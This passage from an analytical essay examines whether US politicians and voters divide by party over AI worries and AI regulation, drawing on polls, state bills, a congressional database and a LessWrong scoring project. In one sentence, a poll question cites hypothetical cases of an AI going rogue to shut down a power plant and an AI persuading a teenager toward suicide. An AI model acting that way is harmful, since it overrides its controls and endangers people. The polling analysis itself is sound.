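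Officials' support for regulating AI rose between 2022 and 2023, although the effects they expected from AI did not change significantly. Hatz and colleagues report that support rose much more among Republicans, a majority of whom favoured government regulation by 2023. However, the difference between the parties' changes was not statistically significant in their model, so the gap between the parties may not have narrowed.

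### More recent state bills

Both sets of surveys predate today's AI systems, and the politics have changed too. Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for cooperation is shrinking as companies lobby more effectively and proposals move from notices to stricter rules. They also point to the 2025 Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance set aside AI safety in favour of AI opportunity in his speech. That could give Republicans a party position on AI safety, the subject closest to catastrophic risk.

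State legislatures have continued to regulate. President Trump had warned states not to do so, but six months later they were increasingly doing it anyway, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). Several of the 2026 bills return to the present harms that Jacobson and colleagues studied:

- California's legislature passed SB 947, which would stop employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, note that no other state has such a ban. In mid-September it was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision.
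- Both houses in New York passed a bill under which businesses with more than 50 employees may have to report each year on how AI affects hiring and business practices. Its two sponsors are Democrats, according to Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026).
- New Jersey legislators were considering four bills in November on AI in employment, housing and insurance decisions, as Brodner (2026), in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*, reports.

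California has also worked on checking AI models themselves. In June, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) described proposals for safety standards in independent assessments of AI systems. Tobey and colleagues report that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. Outside testing could help prevent a catastrophe, but it could also uncover bias or security flaws, so a vote for it does not show which danger a legislator had in mind.

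We can learn little about party divisions from the fact that these bills passed, because Democrats control the legislatures of all three states and can pass most laws without Republican votes. The roll calls would be more informative. If the parties divide over existing disputes, Republicans would probably oppose rules on hiring and firing more often than rules on testing the most powerful models. If cost to business matters most, they would probably oppose both about equally often when the burden on companies is similar.

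Trump's opposition to state regulation complicates that test. A Republican legislator who fears an AI catastrophe may now vote against a safety bill out of loyalty to the president, or because national rules seem better than 50 sets of state rules. Votes would then divide by party even if legislators in both parties were equally worried.

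## Members of Congress compared with voters

State legislators in both parties worried about AI but disagreed about formal rules. Members of Congress seem even more sharply divided, while polls often find Republican and Democratic voters about equally worried. This contrast is the main evidence for the claim that ideology divides politicians but not the public. The comparison is fair only if politicians and voters are giving the same kind of opinion.

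### Two attempts to score Congress

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS, built a database of members' public statements about AI and the AI bills they had proposed, and found enough material to sort 256 of the 535 senators and representatives into three groups. Members who had sponsored safeguards or spoken sceptically about AI usually counted as critical, those who had argued for deregulation to advance AI usually counted as positive, and those in between counted as mixed. Nearly 70% of Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% critical, while nearly 60% of Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% positive.

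The categories combine a member's view of AI with their view of regulation. A Republican who feared AI, but feared China building it first even more, might call for faster data centre permits and be counted as positive. A Democrat who was enthusiastic about AI but wanted states to keep their own rules might be counted as critical. Some of the party gap is therefore ordinary disagreement about how much government should regulate business.

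Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective" and tried to correct for this by emailing every member. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 sent statements. Press staff for Democrats objected so often to the word "critical" that Mathur moved a dozen Democrats to "mixed", which lowered the critical share of the 134 Democrats in the database by about nine points. Representative Dave Min, for example, had warned that failing to prepare for AI could bring "a revolution", but sent a statement that also praised AI's exciting innovation. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted a more positive label. The final categories therefore partly reflect how members want to be described, and the gap between the parties was wider before the changes.

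*What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post, used language models instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored the statements on how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their position. The post plotted these scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

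Members' ideology had no visible relationship with taking AGI seriously. It also showed little clear relationship with worry about existential risk, although a majority of the most worried members were Democrats. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to treat the race with China as the only thing that mattered.

One party can make up most of the most worried members even when the parties differ little on average. Suppose the two parties' worry scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the average Democrat 0.3 standard deviations above the average Republican. The correlation between party and worry would be only 0.15, which is hard to see on a plot. But Democrats would make up about two-thirds of the members who score more than two standard deviations above the overall average.

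The post's list of members who take AGI most seriously is more informative. It names ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. The post describes nine of the ten Democrats as at least somewhat concerned about safety, compared with at most four of the ten Republicans. Six of the Republicans and one Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, talk only or mainly about the race with China. If party made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6 times in 100. So members of both parties may expect equally powerful AI but fear different things about it, though this rests on only 20 people.

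The scores have other weaknesses. The author left out 151 members because Claude found no substantial quotes for them. Each score is an average of the numbers GPT-4o might have given, weighted by their probabilities. If 30 and 90 were equally likely, the member got 60, the same score as a member who was clearly somewhat worried. The author checked many quotes and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores.

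The author also thought that moderates looked less worried than members further to the left or right. A commenter replied that Congress has few moderates, so the plot would show few worried moderates even if ideology had no effect. Another commenter, who works in politics, warned that politicians can say they are concerned about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

These results are compatible with the NOTUS database because the two projects measured different opinions. For example, a Republican might expect AGI soon and want to cut regulation so that America builds it first. NOTUS would probably class this member as positive, like most of the party. The LessWrong post would rank the same member among those who take AGI most seriously, near the bottom on existential risk and near the top on China. Party predicts what members want to do about AI much better than it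 predicts how powerful they expect AI to become.

### Voters' worries by party

**Extinction.** In an April 2025 national poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). The article describes the answers as worry in one place and belief in another, but agreeing that AI is a threat is closer to judging probability than to expressing concern. If the poll had included 400 people from each party, the seven-point gap would be at the edge of statistical significance.

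Later polls also suggest that this fear crosses party lines. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a September 2026 Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that danger and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters put particular weight on staying ahead of other countries. Voters thus seem to disagree more about China than about how powerful AI could become, as do the members of Congress who take AGI seriously.

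The same month, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults what the government should prioritise in its approach to AI. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar shares in both parties. It is easy to agree with this goal because the question mentions no downside. In 2023, 63% of Americans supported banning AI smarter than humans, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. Neither party has that many supporters, so support for a ban also crossed party lines.

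**Jobs.** The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026. Among employed people, 50% of Democrats, 41% of independents and 32% of Republicans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The parties differed less when AP-NORC asked about protecting American workers in general, rather than people's own jobs, and gave it similar importance. Differences in age or occupation could explain why Democrats feel more exposed, even if the parties see AI the same way.

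Education probably isn't the explanation. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), which surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, found that voters with a college degree were much less worried about losing their jobs to AI. Democrats are more likely to have degrees, so education alone would make them less worried than Republicans.

Beliefs about AI's wider economic effects also vary somewhat by party. Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and workers, including whether it would replace workers or make them more productive. They used latent class analysis to sort the answers into four types of belief. One group of respondents expected AI to help workers and consumers, and another expected it to replace workers and harm consumers. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies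 that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining.

In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein and colleagues conclude that these beliefs are already "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines". A later version of the paper appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2026. The study is the best academic evidence that the public is divided, but its abstract does not report how large the division is, and in a sample of 6,056 even a correlation of 0.03 would be statistically significant. The study also covers only economic effects, so it does not show whether party predicts fear of extinction equally well.

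**Misinformation and bias.** In the Massachusetts poll, 65% of Americans said AI would increase the spread of false information. Eichen and colleagues don't break that figure down by party, but they describe apprehension about AI as fairly consistent across parties. The most direct evidence on public worry about biased decisions is still Clearer Thinking's survey, which found a weak link with conservatism. It found no comparable link for misinformation.

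**AI in general.** Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* reports that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans in a 2025 Pew survey were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap was similarly small in the Wisconsin survey of October 2025. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. This 24-point gap is the clearest sign that the parties differ in worry itself.

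The table collects the published figures, with worries first and then questions about pace and policy.

| Question | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Tech Brew, 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
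| Worried about own job or hours | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| Risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | YouGov, May 2026 | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government should regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
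| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |

Democrats gave the more worried answer on every question, so these figures give no sign that party predicts worry about jobs and worry about extinction in opposite directions. Party may predict one more strongly than the other. The party gap is 18 points for jobs and 7 for humanity's future, but the figures come from polls taken almost a year apart, and one question asked about worry and the other about belief.

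The two September polls have larger gaps than most of the earlier ones. The parties may have moved apart in 2026, or the larger gaps may come from differences in the questions. Two groups with similar views overall can still differ in how many people choose the strongest answer, "very serious."

### Politicians and voters on the same question

The evidence initially seems strong that party divides members of Congress more than voters. The share of members whom NOTUS classed as critical differs by about 45 points between the parties, while Pew and the Wisconsin survey found gaps of one or two points among voters. Politics was also a weak predictor of worry in Clearer Thinking's survey and the older Pew data.

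But this comparison uses politicians' stance on regulation and voters' worry. Among voters, too, the gap between the parties tends to be larger on regulation than on worry. The next table shows the party gap in percentage points for politicians and voters, with regulation and worry listed separately.

| Opinion | Politicians | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI | 6 (state legislators, 2021–22) | 1 to 24 |
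| Regulation of AI | 29 (state legislators, 2021–22), about 45 (Congress, 2026) | 12 to 24 |

There is no good evidence that politicians are more divided than voters in their worry about AI. The six-point gap among state legislators is within the range for voters, and existential risk was hardly related to ideology in the LessWrong plot. Politicians do seem more divided on regulation, though by much less than comparing a 45-point gap with a one-point gap would suggest. The gap among state legislators was only five points larger than the gap among voters when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether government had done too little.

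Random error in voters' answers could account for some of the remaining difference. The 24-point gap among voters is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.25 between party and the answer, and the 45-point gap in Congress to about 0.46. Voters often answer a single policy question without much thought, and if half the variance in their answers is noise, the true correlation among voters is about 0.35. Noise should matter less for members of Congress, who have staff, records and donors to keep their positions consistent. Mathur's database also covers only the members who had said or done enough about AI to be classified, and voters with equally strong opinions might be more divided than the rest of the public.

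Eichen and colleagues argue that voters are "of one mind" on regulation, because party had no significant effect after they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But ideology overlaps so much with party that controlling for it could hide a real difference between the parties' voters.

The Wisconsin survey asked the same people about both AI risk and AI policy. The parties barely differed on risk. On policy, Eom and colleagues found that 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research. The gap shrank to four points when the money came from industry (57% and 53%), so Republicans were evidently reacting to federal spending more than to AI. Democrats in the survey were more supportive of both kinds of funding, although Democrats in Congress are more critical of AI than Republicans there.

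On other policy questions too, voters divide most where an AI question overlaps with an existing dispute between the parties, much as state legislators did. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) finds that large majorities of both parties in competitive states and districts favour a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first in May 2026. But six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans gave more importance to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm.

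Members of Congress do not divide over every AI bill either. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill, and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban. The House voted 409 to 2 to pass the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI. Mathur cites these votes as evidence that cooperation is still possible, but suggests that the proposed ban had attracted so much criticism that Senate Republicans had little choice, in which case the Senate vote may hide private disagreement.

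Toscano and Stone found that both Trump and Harris voters from 2024 favoured regulating AI companies. About 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make companies liable for harm to children. Nearly the same share supported major penalties when an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide (70%) as when one went rogue and shut down a power plant (69%). As a group, voters considered a dangerous loss of control about as deserving of punishment as a kind of harm that has already happened, but these averages can't show whether the same people wanted both penalties. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against blocking state AI laws, though they tried to word the questions neutrally.

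*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* asked 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents the same questions at the same time, which is the best way to compare the two groups. Politicians were more likely to think AI would complement workers, and they favoured long-term responses. Citizens more often expected AI to replace workers and wanted protection from short-term harm. These differences remained after adjustment for the groups' different make-up. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers several countries, also finds that elites and other people differ systematically in their views on regulation.

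That is a difference between the average views of politicians and citizens, and it does not show how divided each group is internally. Politicians could be more optimistic than voters and just as divided between left and right. Answering the question about ideology would require comparing left and right within each of the two Canadian samples. The abstract does not report that comparison, but the study's design is suited to it.

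### How party leaders could divide voters

Voters who have no settled view of a new issue can adopt the view of politicians they trust. This divides the public only if party leaders take clearly different positions and their supporters notice, but only some of those supporters need to change their minds.

Suppose 65% of each party's voters want stricter AI rules. Republican leaders then oppose the rules, Democratic leaders support them, and 30% of each party's voters adopt their leaders' position. Support falls to about 46% among Republicans and rises to about 76% among Democrats. The parties are now 30 points apart, although the leaders had no effect on the views of 70% of voters.

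Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that Borwein and colleagues expect "political entrepreneurs", politicians or activists who win support by taking up new issues, to exploit fears of job loss or hopes of growth. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the Annenberg survey, thinks the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do".

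The Annenberg survey hints at how much a leader's name matters. The parties differed by 24 points on whether government had done too little about AI, but by 65 points on whether Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump (73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes). The Annenberg Public Policy Center emphasises that this was the smallest gap among the eight issues it tested, with immigration, inflation and the economy at 75 or 76 points. It is still very large for a subject on which voters are supposed to agree. Because respondents had to compare two politicians, their answers partly measure loyalty to them, and that loyalty is what would lead voters to adopt their party leader's position on AI.

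Trust in regulators depends on party. In the 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while about a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. In June 2026, CBS News found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. While a Republican is president, a Democrat can want strict AI rules but expect the government to write bad ones.

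In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 that gap had closed, because concern had grown among Democrats and fallen among Republicans since 2023. Trump's return to office may have reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats. Alternatively, Democrats may have learned more about AI's harms while Republicans started to use AI at work. In either case, the equality that Pew found in 2025 may be temporary, and Democrats may become the more concerned party if the trends continue.

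In an experiment, Toscano and Stone found that a candidate's position on AI can affect voters' support for the candidate, but they did not test whether leaders influence voters' views on AI. They told each respondent about one candidate, randomly varying the candidate's party and stance on AI, and asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favoured Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but Republicans in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed them. Testing a leader's influence would mean attributing the same AI policy to Trump for some people and to a Democrat for others, then asking everyone what they think of the policy.

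In another part of their survey, Toscano and Stone showed voters several public statements about AI without the speakers' names. Among these voters, 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's attack on AI as "against the working man," and 35% agreed with a call to cut red tape from David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. Asking a second group about the same statements with the names attached would show how much the speaker's name affects agreement.

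### Trump's positions and the 2026 midterms

Republican voters have heard Trump take different positions on AI regulation. After Congress twice failed to block state AI laws, he ordered officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. In June 2026 he signed an order that added some oversight of AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by September leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which Trump opposed, arguing that it would give China an advantage. His most consistent message has been that America should preserve its lead over China, and this is also the subject on which his voters differ most clearly from others.

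Two polls allow a rough comparison of opinion on the pace of AI before and after Trump rejected a slowdown. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In late September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought so. The 14-point drop among Republicans, with almost no change among Democrats, is consistent with Republicans backing away from this view after Trump rejected a slowdown.

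Sampling error alone would probably not widen the gap from 9 points to 22. But YouGov uses an opt-in sample and AP-NORC a probability panel, and the two polls may also differ in wording or preceding questions. The September YouGov poll on serious risks found a similarly wide gap, which makes a real shift more plausible, but its question was different. Repeating either pollster's earlier question in a new poll by the same pollster would provide much better evidence.

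Even so, 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast after Trump had opposed slowing it down, and 67% of all adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI, and roughly three in ten said neither party was. Leaders have less influence over an issue when their own supporters doubt them on it.

Before the election, pollsters could not even agree on which party voters preferred on AI:

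- A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%, and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also found a significant Democratic advantage.
- AP-NORC found 23% for Democrats, 21% for Republicans and 39% who trusted neither.

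The polls disagree partly because they offered different answers. Quinnipiac asked voters which party would do better and recorded "no difference" only when they volunteered it, as 13% did. AP-NORC's results include people who trusted neither party and people who trusted both equally. Many of the voters who picked a party in the Quinnipiac poll may have had no strong preference on AI and chosen the party they liked better in general. In the same poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, far more than preferred the Democrats on AI.

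The Republicans' loss in the November midterms is weak evidence of what voters think about AI. Most midterm voters in the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed all 50 states, were exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Someone who voted against the president's party for that reason could hold any view of AI.

The exit polls are more useful because pollsters asked about something specific. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their community. Mathur had already noted that both Republican and Democratic voters mostly opposed local data centres, even though many Republican members of Congress want to build them faster. On this question, the clearest disagreement is between Republican politicians and their own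 voters. But people can object to a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or water use without worrying about either biased decisions or extinction.

Better evidence on whether voters follow their leaders may come from a new study by Beatrice Magistro. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months. If each survey includes about 800 people from each party, the study should usually detect a change of 10 points or more in the gap between the parties. Its questions are about work, wages and prices, so it could show the parties separating over jobs but not over extinction. Adding one question about catastrophe to each survey would let Magistro see whether party leaders divide voters over both worries or only one.
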